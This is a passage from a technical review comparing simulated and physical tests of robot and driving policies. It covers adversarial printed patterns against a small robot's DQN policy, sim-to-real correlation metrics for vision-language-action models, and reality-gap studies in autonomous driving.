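Huang and colleagues had only suggested painting a road to confuse a driving policy. Pan and colleagues tested a related idea on an Anki Vector, a toy-sized robot with a camera. They trained a DQN policy to steer it around an enclosed playground. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right. It earned 3 points for moving forward and lost 10 for hitting anything.

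The team printed two patterns meant to make the policy choose a particular bad action, and placed each in the robot's view. They designed one using the network's weights and the other using only the network's responses to test images. Each pattern stayed the same as the robot's view of it changed, so it had to work despite printing errors, different lighting and imprecise placement. The tests covered five positions and 50 viewing angles, from 60° on one side to 60° on the other.

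| Position of the pattern | Success, weights known | Success, weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

The results suggest that a fixed, printed object can mislead a deep RL policy through a real camera. The size of the effect is uncertain because the results include no figures for a plain sheet of paper or a random pattern. A policy picking at random among the three actions would take the targeted action a third of the time, which is about the success rate for several positions.

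Pan and colleagues did include a random-noise control in a simulated driving game, TORCS. Random noise did not lower the policy's score of 571, while most of their full-strength attacks reduced it to below 50. But both the task and the policy were different from those in the robot experiment. The paper reports no simulated run of the robot's task, so it shows that a physical attack is possible but does not test whether a simulator could have predicted it.

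In the same paper, the team changed the friction and bumps of the simulated road by up to 10%, but did not try this on a robot. They suggested that such interference may be the more realistic danger because it needs no access to the policy's software.

### Robot arms in matched scenes

The most detailed comparison here for manipulation concerns policies trained by imitation. In 2026, Peng and colleagues tested three VLAs from their ManiGuard benchmark (π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6) in simulation and on a physical Franka arm. They had fine-tuned all three on the benchmark's demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Instead of using an adversary, they made ordinary changes to the scene in advance, then checked whether the arm completed its task and whether it broke a safety rule along the way.

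The two tasks were to retrieve an object from crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything, and to open a cabinet drawer without knocking over objects in its path. Both in simulation and on the physical arm, each VLA attempted each task 30 times in an ordinary scene and 30 times in altered scenes. In half of the altered runs the target had a new colour, and in the other half the objects had moved. The twelve conditions required 360 runs in simulation and 360 on the arm. At three minutes each, the physical runs would take 18 hours.

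Adding up the team's counts for the three VLAs gives the following totals, each out of 90 runs.

| Task and scene | Successes, simulated | Successes, physical | Runs with a broken rule, simulated | Runs with a broken rule, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, ordinary | 57 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Tableware, altered | 41 | 49 | 0 | 53 |
| Drawer, ordinary | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Drawer, altered | 10 | 10 | 19 | 37 |

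Success rates in simulation and on the physical arm agreed well. Over all runs, the VLAs succeeded 36% of the time in simulation and 37% on the arm. Across the twelve conditions, the simulated and physical success rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For safe success, meaning that the arm completed the task without breaking a rule, the correlation was 0.88. The three VLAs also ranked in the same order of safe success in simulation and on the arm in all four settings, though some of the rankings were close. In the ordinary tableware scene, for example, π0.5 had 24 safe successes in simulation and π0 had 23.

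Safety violations in simulation did not match those on the physical arm. The VLAs broke a rule in 13% of simulated runs and 34% of physical ones, and the correlation across conditions was 0.09. No simulated tableware run had a violation, so the three VLAs could be ranked in simulation only on the drawer task. Results on the physical arm agreed with two of the six pairwise comparisons from that task. GR00T N1.6, for example, had the most violations in simulation in both the ordinary drawer scene and the altered ones. On the arm, it had the most in the ordinary scene (21 in 30 runs) but the fewest in the altered ones (4).

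### Why didn't the safety violations match?

The six tableware conditions, which all had a simulated violation rate of zero, do not explain the weak correlation. A correlation can be misleading when half the points have the same value, but dropping these six conditions lowers it from 0.09 to about 0.02.

The correlation of 0.09 is still imprecise. Its 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.6 even if the twelve conditions were independent, and they aren't, because the same three VLAs appear in all of them. In the drawer task, the simulated counts ranged only from 4 to 12 violations in 30 runs, and chance alone would produce about two-thirds of the variation between them. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that simulated and physical violations are unrelated. More simulated runs would easily reduce the noise in the simulated counts.

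The altered tableware scenes are much better evidence of a mismatch, because the simulation recorded 0 violations in 90 runs, while the physical tests recorded 53 in 90. Anyone relying on the simulation would have greatly underestimated the risk of violations. A small sample doesn't explain the zero, since seven versions of the VLAs made 5,775 attempts at tableware tasks across the whole simulated benchmark without a recorded violation, including many attempts in which the arm touched something and failed. Either the simulated tableware is unusually hard to knock over or the simulated test doesn't register violations that a person would.

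Part of the problem may be that a program checked the rules in simulation, while the operator judged the physical runs. If the operator counted a wobble or a light knock as a violation, the physical rate would be too high by comparison. But the operator recorded 4 violations in the ordinary tableware scene and 53 in the altered ones, and strict scoring alone would not explain that increase unless the operator's standard changed. The team could check for a scoring difference without more robot time by having the operator score videos of simulated runs and comparing the results with the program's.

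Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes also matched only approximately. They used one physical scene for each task. In a crowded scene, a cup that stands a centimetre closer to the target might turn a near miss into a collision. This could affect safety far more than success, because the arm can still retrieve the target after knocking over the cup. In the altered tableware scenes, for instance, 28 of the 49 physical successes broke a rule.

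A low violation rate can also mean that the arm did very little. Before fine-tuning, the VLAs seemed to behave safely in about 80% of simulated runs, but in at least half of those runs they never touched an object that mattered to the task. Inactivity may also explain GR00T N1.6's good record in the altered drawer scenes, since it succeeded in only 3 of the 30 physical runs. The counts for the matched scenes don't include how often each VLA touched something, so they can't confirm or rule this out.

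The agreement on success is encouraging for comparing finished VLAs on these two tasks, but the disagreement on safety is a serious warning for robustness research, which mostly studies failures. The disagreement does not yet measure how badly simulators predict accidents, because the simulator, scene layout and scoring all differed at once.

Peng and colleagues compare ManiGuard with eleven other benchmarks, six for robot manipulation and five for AI agents that plan or carry out physical tasks. By their account, only three of the eleven (RedVLA, OopsieVerse and SENTINEL) include even partial evaluation on a real robot.

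### Which claims do the hardware results support?

Shi and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a physical robot running a deep RL policy with a strong field record can fall because of small input errors, if an adversary chooses the errors and also controls the commands. Pan and colleagues' result supports the narrower claim that a printed pattern can mislead a small robot's policy, although a control pattern would have made the evidence more convincing. Peng and colleagues recorded a VLA opening the drawer only after knocking over an object, both in simulation and on the physical arm, so that kind of failure was not limited to simulation. The Ant study is evidence only that weaknesses exist in simulated policies.

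There is less evidence that simulation ranks policies in the same order as tests on physical robots. Shi and colleagues found their retrained policy more robust than the original both in simulation and on the robot, but they compared only two policies and did not publish the number of runs. Peng and colleagues ranked three VLAs in two scenes, and the simulated and physical rankings matched for safe success but not for violations. A claim about training methods would require training several policies with each competing method and testing them on hardware, which none of these studies did.

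No study here supports a claim about how often weaknesses found in simulation would appear on physical robots. Pan and colleagues' percentages come from tests in which someone deliberately placed a pattern in front of the robot, so they don't measure how often the policy would fail in ordinary use. Peng and colleagues' simulated and physical success rates happened to agree closely overall, but in scenes with altered tableware the violation rate was 0% in simulation and 59% on the physical robot.

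The published record may also make simulated attacks look more reliable than they are. Suppose ten teams each try an attack developed in simulation on a physical robot, and only the two that succeed publish. Readers would see two successes out of two. The papers would still show that some simulated weaknesses carry over to physical robots, but any estimate of how often this happens based on them would be much too high.

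Researchers have published some disagreements between simulation and physical robots, as Peng and colleagues did with safety violations and Raffin and colleagues did with their walking robot. In both cases, the comparison would have been interesting whatever the result. An attack that fails on the physical robot is harder to write about because the failure has two possible explanations. The robot may not have the weakness, or the adversary, which was also trained in simulation, may have relied on the simulator's errors.

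## Do simulated scores predict real scores, and does realism help?

A policy trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors, just as an adversary can. Researchers check how well simulated scores predict real ones by running several policies both in a simulator and on physical robots. In comparisons published between 2024 and 2026, carefully built simulators often ranked vision-language-action models (VLAs) in roughly the same order as physical tests did, even when the models' simulated success rates were far below their real ones. Most of those VLAs learned mainly from recordings of real robots. The agreement in rankings can fail when some of the policies were trained in the simulator itself, as most deep RL policies are.

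### Measuring agreement

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a video of a real scene into a simulated copy. In one test, Store Marker, a Franka arm has to open a drawer, put a marker inside and close it. The team fine-tuned three VLAs on 50 real demonstrations of the task, then ran each 25 times in simulation and 25 times on the real arm.

| | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | Average |
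|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 48% | 60% | 32% | 47% |
| Simulated success | 4% | 20% | 0% | 8% |

Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line. With x for the real scores, y for the simulated ones and a bar for an average, it is

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

It is 1 for a perfect rising line and −1 for a perfect falling one. In Store Marker, the real scores differ from their average by 1.3, 13.3 and −14.7 points, and the simulated scores by −4, 12 and −8, so

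r = 272 / √(394.7 × 224) ≈ 0.915

The correlation is high even though simulated success averaged 8% and real success 47%, because the formula subtracts each set's average before comparing the scores.

Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. π0.5 ranks first, π0 second and GR00T N1.6 last in both sets of scores, so the correlation is 1.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, found weaknesses in both measures. If the policies have similar real scores, small random differences can change Pearson correlation drastically. Spearman correlation counts a swap between two neighbouring policies the same whether they differ by one percentage point or fifty. The team proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each mistake by its size:

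MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[ (Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ) ]

R and S are the real and simulated success rates of the N policies. The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any policy it is wrongly ordered with, then averages these differences over all the policies.

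Store Marker has no wrongly ordered pairs, so its MMRV is 0. Suppose the first two simulated scores were swapped, giving π0 20% and π0.5 4%. Those two policies would then be in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.12. Each contributes 0.12 and GR00T N1.6 contributes nothing, so

MMRV = (0.12 + 0.12 + 0) / 3 = 0.08

The same swap would lower Pearson correlation to 0.27 and Spearman correlation to 0.5.

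A low MMRV can also mean that the policies were nearly equal, because MMRV cannot exceed the largest real difference between any two of them. If all the policies are within five percentage points of one another, even a completely reversed ranking would have an MMRV of at most 0.05. It is therefore useful to compare an MMRV with the average for a random ranking, which would be 0.15 for Store Marker.

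None of the three measures supports a claim about how often a policy fails. On SimFoundry's four easier tasks, five policies with no training on those tasks averaged 47% success in simulation and 49% on the real arm. On its three harder tasks, including Store Marker, the averages were 14% in simulation and 50% on the real arm. The harder tasks have several steps, and a run fails if any step fails.

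When the team began the simulated Store Marker runs with the drawer already open, success rose to 52%, 76% and 36%, so opening the drawer was apparently the main obstacle in simulation. The similarity between these rates and the real ones is no evidence that the simulator had become accurate, because the physical arm still had to open the drawer.

### How many policies are behind a correlation?

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli et al., 2026) tested policies on 120 simulated tabletop tasks, ten times each. For four of the policies, it compared success rates with ratings from RoboArena, a shared real-world test. Both ranked the four policies in the same order (Spearman correlation 1.00). The Pearson correlation was only 0.68, but this matters less because RoboArena's Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons and need not increase linearly with success rate.

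RoboLab's correct ranking of the four policies is encouraging but weak evidence, because a simulator whose scores were unrelated to real performance would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting the order right. The two weakest policies had similar simulated success rates, 5.0% and 3.4%, so repeating the test might swap them, which would lower the Spearman correlation to 0.8.

Two other benchmarks report high correlations between simulated and real scores. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real success at picking up objects and at opening and closing furniture, using three VLAs from the π family and Cui and colleagues' policies for a handheld-style gripper. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared eight policies' scores in a simulator learned from video with their scores in RoboArena.

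| Comparison | Policies | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Six | 0.924 | – | 0.056 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Three or five per task | 0.911 | – | 0.018 |
| Yang and colleagues | Four | 0.68 | 1.00 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Three π VLAs and Cui and colleagues' policies | 0.96 | 0.98 | – |
| Jeon and colleagues | Eight | 0.989 | 0.970 | – |

The result for eight policies is much harder to explain by chance, since eight policies can be ranked in 40,320 ways. Each of SimFoundry's three-policy results is weak evidence on its own. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still produce a Pearson correlation of 0.915 or more about 13% of the time. The results are stronger together because the correlation was at least 0.81 on all seven tasks, although the tasks share policies and so aren't independent.

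The choice of policies also matters. Three of the six policies Li and colleagues tested were the same network, RT-1, saved at the beginning of training, after 15% of it and at the end. Almost any sensible test should rank the fully trained network above the one saved at the beginning. Robustness researchers often compare policies that are much closer in performance, and even real-world trials may not establish which is better. In Store Marker, π0.5 beat π0 by 12 points on the physical arm, but with 25 runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 14 points.

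### Policies trained in the simulator

A policy tends to score higher in the simulator it trained in than in the real world, even if the simulator is right on average. In an invented example, a robot's floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. Policy A succeeds 90% of the time on slippery floors and 50% on rough ones, and policy B does the reverse, so each averages 70%. Training in a simulator with one randomly chosen floor will produce whichever policy suits that floor, and that policy will score 90% there. On a new floor chosen the same way, it will average 70%.

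Muratore and colleagues (2019) call this the simulation optimization bias. Let J(θ, ξ) be the reward that a policy with weights θ can expect in a simulator with physical settings ξ, such as friction. The team draws n settings at random and trains the policy to maximize its average reward over them:

Ĵ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

Then, averaging over all the settings the team might have drawn,

E[ max_θ Ĵ(θ) ] ≥ max_θ E[ Ĵ(θ) ]

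The left side is the score the team can expect to measure after perfect training. The right side is the best score any single policy could achieve across the whole range of physical settings. The inequality holds because the policy that does best on whichever settings the team draws scores at least as well on them as any other policy, including the one that is best overall.

Drawing more settings reduces the bias. With two random floors instead of one, the team would measure 80% on average, and with many floors the average would approach 70%. This is one reason domain randomization helps, but it only covers settings the team thought to vary. If the real robot lies outside the simulated range, that adds another error, which can make the simulated score too high or too low.

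The same reasoning works in reverse for a learned adversary, which is trained to minimize reward instead of maximizing it. Its attack will tend to look more damaging in the simulator where it trained than under newly drawn settings. This tends to make a policy look too fragile, the opposite of the false confidence encouraged by training the policy in a simulator, but the two biases need not cancel.

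Choosing between saved versions of a network causes a smaller bias of the same kind. Ranawaka and colleagues tested their simulator-trained policies in simulation every 1,000 training steps and ran the best version on the physical arm. If ten versions all had a true success rate of 50% and each was tested in 25 independent runs, the best would score about 65% on average by luck alone.

The results also show how much the training data can matter. The team fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 on either simulated or real demonstrations of Store Marker. Both networks had already been trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robot arms.

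| Policy | Fine-tuned on | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Simulated demonstrations | 16% | 4% |
| π0 | Real demonstrations | 4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | Simulated demonstrations | 60% | 20% |
| π0.5 | Real demonstrations | 20% | 60% |

Of the two versions of π0.5, the one with the higher simulated score does worse on the real arm by 40 points. Across all four policies, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores is −0.35 and MMRV is 0.42. On the same simulator and task, the correlation was 0.915 and MMRV was 0 when all the policies had been fine-tuned on real demonstrations.

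The pattern did not hold for stacking a bowl and a cup on a plate, where the simulator-trained policies did slightly better on the real arm than in simulation. Over the three tasks, though, the simulator-trained policies averaged 51% in simulation and 39% on the real arm, while the policies trained on real data averaged 21% in simulation and 63% on the real arm.

In an even clearer example, the team trained policies for a two-armed robot from scratch on simulated demonstrations of opening a bin, throwing away a cup and closing the bin. A policy trained with one simulated version of the objects succeeded 97% of the time in simulation and never on the robot. Adding one, three or nine variations of the objects to the training data left simulated success at 97% or 98% but raised real success to 9%, 45% and 28%, respectively. The simulated scores were all too close to 100% to predict which policy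 would work on the robot.

These policies learned by imitation, so the results don't measure the bias in deep RL. That bias may well be larger, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward in the simulator, while imitation copies demonstrations already judged successful. Raffin and colleagues' walking robot, whose SAC policy barely moved on hardware, is an example from deep RL. Li and colleagues also cite Kadian and colleagues, who noted in their work on robot navigation that policies trained in simulation may exploit a simulator's imperfections.

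Ranking simulator-trained policies together with policies trained on real data is especially risky, because the simulator may favour one group and penalize the other.

### Which kinds of realism help?

When Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, their collection of simulated manipulation tests, they concentrated on how the arm moves and how the scene looks rather than on copying real scenes exactly. They then measured how each change affected the ranking.

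To match the arm's movements, the team took recordings of a real robot and replayed the same actions in simulation. They compared the two paths using the average distance between the real and simulated positions of the gripper,

(1/T) Σ ‖ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ‖

plus a similar term for its orientation. A search program then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to make the total as small as possible. This needed no new robot time because the recordings were already public. With the settings copied from the real controller, the simulated arm missed a can that the real arm had picked up. After tuning, it grasped the can.

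Better tracking also improved the ranking of policies on this task. As path error fell from 0.432 to 0.267, and then to 0.131 with the tuned setting, MMRV fell from 0.100 to 0.070 to 0.031. This is evidence from only three settings on one task, but the effect is plausible because every policy's actions pass through the controller.

Appearance was less straightforward. The team tested three policies that opened and closed a drawer under combinations of three visual changes: pasting a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, putting real textures on the drawer, and recolouring the robot to match photographs.

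| Changes to the images | MMRV | Average gap between simulated and real success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 27 points |
| Drawer and robot textures | 0.087 | 33 points |
| Real background | 0.087 | 20 points |
| Real background and drawer texture | 0.142 | 25 points |
| Real background, drawer and robot textures | 0.050 | 14 points |

Adding the drawer texture to the real background made both numbers worse. Li and colleagues suggest that policies have trouble with images whose parts don't match, such as a realistic drawer beside an artificial-looking arm. With only three policies, swapping two in the ranking changes MMRV considerably, so the exact values deserve little weight. Still, the result is a good reason to check whether each improvement in realism helps.

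The team also tried randomly varying the simulated lighting, backgrounds and textures and averaging the results, which resembles domain randomization but happens during testing instead of training. This predicted the ranking of their six policies less well than one carefully matched appearance did, with an average MMRV of 0.143 instead of 0.056. Although variety during training can make a policy more tolerant, adding it during testing exposes a policy trained on real images to more scenes that look unlike its training data.

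Changing the can's mass, the gripper's friction or the drawer's friction within plausible ranges altered SIMPLER's success rates by up to 15 points but left the ranking of policies mostly intact. Switching to a different physics engine gave similar results. SIMPLER's tasks mostly involve picking up, moving or pulling rigid objects, so these results may not hold for assembly tasks with tight fits, where contact forces determine whether a peg goes in.

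### Three simulators and the same policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two newer benchmarks, VLA-Arena and REALM. The study tested five VLAs on nine simulated tasks, seven of them in SIMPLER, and on matching tasks with a real arm. Each test changed the image (blur or lighting, for example), the wording of the instruction, the layout of the scene or the object the robot had to handle.

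| Simulator | Average Pearson | Average Spearman | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's Pearson correlation is far below the 0.924 in its original validation, which used different robots, tasks and policies. A good validation result may therefore not hold for other robots, tasks or policies, even with the same software.

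The differences between the simulators are uncertain because the real measurements are noisy. The team made five real runs for each combination of policy, task and change, or about 45 for each policy under each kind of change. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so part of the disagreement between the simulated and real rankings may come from errors in the real ranking.

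The study attributes REALM's lead to realism, especially in its images. To check that the choice of object didn't explain the lead, the team replaced a banana in one REALM task with five other foods, and the order of the policies stayed the same. This supports only part of the argument, because the simulators also differ in their physics engines, scenes and controllers. Results were also mixed across types of change. When the team changed the wording of instructions, VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly, while REALM's Spearman correlation was 0.6. When they changed the images, VLA-Arena's correlation was 0 and REALM's was again 0.6. A simulator may need realistic images to predict the effects of visual changes but not the effects of changes in wording.

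The team then fine-tuned the VLAs on demonstrations from REALM before testing them there. With ten demonstrations per task, the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875 and MMRV halved to 0.015. Some policies became less successful at some tasks, so higher scores alone don't explain the improvement. Fine-tuning probably reduced the performance drop caused by unfamiliar images, which had affected some policies more than others.

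Fine-tuning on twenty demonstrations still gave a reasonable ranking, but it distorted the policies' responses to disturbances more than skipping fine-tuning did. The team attributes this to the networks beginning to fit the narrow simulated tasks and becoming less sensitive to changes such as new wording. This is a serious problem for robustness research, because the extra training can hide the weaknesses that the test is supposed to find. The team could tell that ten demonstrations were better than twenty only because they had real results to compare with, and someone without a robot would have to guess.

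### SimFoundry and PolaRiS

The need for fine-tuning also helps explain a disagreement over PolaRiS, another system that builds simulated scenes from videos of real ones. Kim and colleagues say its scores correlate strongly with real results. But when Ranawaka and colleagues ran their own policies in it, they found an average Pearson correlation of only about 0.31 and an average MMRV of 0.23, compared with 0.911 and 0.018 in SimFoundry.

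Most policies scored very low in PolaRiS, so their scores are little help in ranking them. On the three harder tasks, no policy succeeded more than 8% of the time, and on one of them every policy scored zero, which leaves Pearson correlation undefined.

The comparison is less fair than it looks. PolaRiS reports that brief fine-tuning on its simulated data is crucial for good correlation, and it supplies a version of π0.5 trained on a mixture of 10% PolaRiS data and 90% DROID data. Ranawaka and colleagues found that this version scored higher than the ordinary π0.5 but left it out of the comparison because they wanted to test policies as they were. They also rebuilt the scenes themselves, using PolaRiS's tools and objects made with SimFoundry.

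This result is good evidence that PolaRiS can mislead users who skip the fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that PolaRiS works badly when used as its developers intended. SimFoundry still has the advantage that it can test an unmodified policy. Fine-tuning changes the network, so a team that fine-tunes measures a slightly different policy from the one it plans to use.

### Can a simulator predict which disturbances matter?

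A simulator might rank policies correctly under normal conditions but mispredict what makes them fail. Li and colleagues tested this with two RT-1 policies, one of them trained on artificially varied images. They changed the background, lighting, table texture and camera position, and added distracting objects, in simulation and in reality.

Camera position and table texture had large effects in both simulation and reality, while lighting and distracting objects had small ones. Some finer details also matched. An unfamiliar plain table colour reduced success by 4% on average in reality and 2% in simulation, while a patterned table reduced it by 25% and 24%.

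The team also used the simulator to predict a weakness before testing it on hardware. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base never picked up a can when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less affected. The team then covered a real robot arm in several kinds of gift wrap, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X. This is one prediction about two policies, but robustness researchers need this kind of evidence because it shows that a weakness that first looked like an artefact of poor graphics also appeared on a real robot.

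*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* makes a broader comparison. For each policy, it measures the harm from each kind of change as

harm = (best score − score with this change) / (best score − worst score)

where best and worst refer to the policy's scores under the different kinds of change. The least harmful change gets 0 and the most harmful gets 1. The averages over the policies were:

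| | Image | Wording | Layout | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | – |

The four changes ranked in the same order of harm in REALM as on the real arm. A team that relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on layout first and underestimated the trouble with new objects. But the measure shows only relative harm. A policy whose scores range from 50% to 52% gets the same 0 and 1 as one whose scores range from 10% to 90%, so agreement in this table doesn't mean the simulator predicted how much performance would fall.

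Both studies used ordinary disturbances chosen in advance, so the results don't show how well a simulator would predict the effects of a learned adversary. Both also measured only success, which Peng and colleagues' simulator predicted much better than it predicted violations of safety rules.

### Simulators learned from video

A learned simulator replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts the next camera image. In Jeon and colleagues' system, the policy looks at the current image and chooses an action. The network receives the earlier images and that action, draws the next image and passes it back to the policy. The probability of a whole video is the product of these steps:

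p(x₁, …, x_N | x₀, a₁, …, a_N) = Π p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

where x₀ is a real starting image, the other x's are generated images and the a's are actions.

A video model can simulate a scene without anyone building a 3D model of it, and its images can look much more like the ones a VLA trained on. The team trained a general video model further on DROID, then gave it starting images from RoboArena and let each of the eight policies act for 30 simulated seconds at a time. Producing the 4,186 videos took about 100 hours on a high-end GPU. One physical robot would need about 209 hours for the same number of runs at three minutes each.

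The main technical difficulty is that errors accumulate. A network trained only on real images learns to continue from error-free images, but during a test it has to continue from its own slightly wrong ones, and each mistake makes the next more likely. Training it on whole videos it generates reduces this problem but teaches it to follow actions less faithfully, because the recorded next image shows what an action did in the real scene, which may no longer match the generated one.

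As a compromise, Jeon and colleagues trained the network on a mix of real images and images it had partly generated itself in a single step. This slowed the accumulation of errors but didn't stop it. On a small set of robot videos, a standard measure of image error rose from 0.053 within the length of the training clips to 0.077 beyond it, compared with a rise from 0.055 to 0.106 when the network was trained on real images alone.

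Objects can still vanish from the generated scene, and a simple success test would count this as a failure by the policy. The team therefore had GPT-4o score each video from 0 to 5 and instructed it to give credit for progress made before the images went wrong. This is sensible for ranking policies in ordinary use. In a robustness test, though, the same instructions might lead GPT-4o to overlook a real failure, such as the policy knocking an object off the table.

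A more basic reason to distrust learned simulators in robustness tests is that the network learns how objects behave only from its training videos. If those videos mostly show ordinary handling, they contain few examples of an arm recovering from a shove or a cup tipping over the edge of a plate. In such cases the network may generate the usual outcome, such as a successful grasp, so that the test misses a failure. It may also generate something impossible, such as a cup disappearing. A conventional physics engine also makes errors in unusual states, but its equations still apply there, and objects don't normally disappear.

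A learned adversary would make this worse, because it earns reward by steering the policy into states where the generated video shows a failure. Some of those failures would come from the policy and others from gaps in the video network's training data, but the adversary would earn the same reward for both.

Jeon and colleagues' learned simulator correlates highly with RoboArena, but the comparison used ordinary starting scenes and overall scores, so it doesn't establish that the simulator is valid for robustness research. The simulator did reproduce at least one real failure, in which a policy chose the wrong object, but that was also in an ordinary scene. Testing its validity for robustness research would require disturbing a physical robot, applying the same disturbance in the simulator, and comparing what happens next.

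## Do failures found in driving simulators occur in real vehicles?

Some do, but a driving simulator can also produce failures that don't occur in the real vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran two driving systems on a small physical car and in a simulated copy of its tracks. The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29, but every simulated failure came from a combination of system and scenario in which the real car never failed. Neither system was trained with deep RL, and very little of the evidence about driving tests concerns systems that were.

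### From recordings to the road

Engineers can replace the simulated parts of a driving test with real ones in stages. The cheapest test that uses real data needs no car. Engineers feed images from a recorded drive to the driving software and check its output for each one.

Software tested on a recording can't affect the input it receives next. If a policy steers slightly too far left in every frame, a real car drifts towards the edge of the road and its camera shows the edge getting closer. The recording still shows the view from the middle of the lane, so an error that would build up over several seconds looks harmless. Replay can also exaggerate a problem by counting a single bad output that the car would have corrected a moment later.

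A software-in-the-loop test restores this feedback. The simulator moves a virtual car according to the software's commands, then produces the next camera image from the car's new position. Some teams also connect the car's own computer, which makes the test hardware-in-the-loop.

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a physical car drives on a track with its real tyres, motor and steering, while its software receives images of a virtual world. A tracking system measures the car's position, and the simulator moves a virtual car to match. Mixed reality instead keeps the car's own camera images and adds virtual obstacles or road users to them.

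| Test | Surroundings | Obstacles and other road users | Sensor data | Vehicle's motion | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | No |
| Software in the loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Yes |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated, as the software sees them | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Yes |
| Mixed reality | Real | Partly or wholly simulated | Real, with virtual objects added | Real | Yes |
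| Road or track | Real | Real | Real | Real | Yes |

A test with more real parts isn't always better. Replay uses real images and is a sensible way to check whether software detects pedestrians, but it can't show whether a policy stays in its lane. Lambertenghi and colleagues, in their 2026 mapping of research on the reality gap in driving, also warn that the usual names don't fully specify a set-up. For example, two vehicle-in-the-loop tests can differ in which parts are real.

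### What 235 studies measured

For that mapping, the team searched for peer-reviewed work published since 2018. Of the 4,195 publications found, 235 met the criteria for studies that measure or reduce the gap in driving tests. Of these 235, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and 222 (94%) report some form of validation or measurement.

The second figure sounds reassuring, but it covers very different kinds of evidence. A study that compares the sharpness of simulated and real images counts, and so does one that compares crash rates. The team sorted most of the measurements into four families:

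| What the study compared | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or what the software detects in it | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measurements from two or more families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Just eight used pass/fail or disengagement rates, the measurements closest to a test verdict. Only 55 studies used a reference with real surroundings, sensing and control for comparison, and 50 of those included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware.

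The mapping counts what researchers reported and does not grade the quality of their work. It also excludes industry reports, so it can't show how thoroughly car companies check their simulators in private. But it is good evidence that most published studies examine one part of the gap at a time.

### Why a good image doesn't guarantee a correct verdict

A simulator error changes a test result only if it alters how the car drives by enough to turn a pass into a failure or a failure into a pass. Measuring the error itself does not show whether it affects the driving or the result.

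Suppose a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h stops one metre short of a pedestrian, and the simulated camera images are perfect. The real car's brakes respond a tenth of a second later than the simulated ones. In that time it travels

(50 / 3.6) × 0.1 ≈ 1.4 metres

so the real car hits the pedestrian. If the simulated car had stopped 20 metres short, the same delay wouldn't have mattered. Making the simulated sky more lifelike, meanwhile, might improve an image-quality score without changing a single steering command.

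A vehicle model can be accurate in ordinary driving and still lead to the wrong verdict in the few scenarios near the limit, which robustness tests are designed to find. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to run matched simulated and physical tests, report how often each kind of disagreement occurs, and separate routine scenarios from those near the limit. From their mapping, they could not determine how many existing studies trace an error through to a changed verdict.

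### One small car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco's experiment comes close to that design. They fitted a Donkey Car, a small-scale vehicle, with a camera and a depth sensor that had a range of five metres. Four motion-capture cameras around each track measured the car's position 100 times a second. The team built a simulated copy of each track from photographs of the floor and measurements of the lane markings.

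The first driving system was a single network that turned camera images into driving commands. It learned by imitation from 50 laps of real driving, which gave nearly 180,000 training images, including mirrored copies. The second was a modular system that grouped the depth sensor's readings into obstacles, planned a path around them, and followed the path with a conventional controller.

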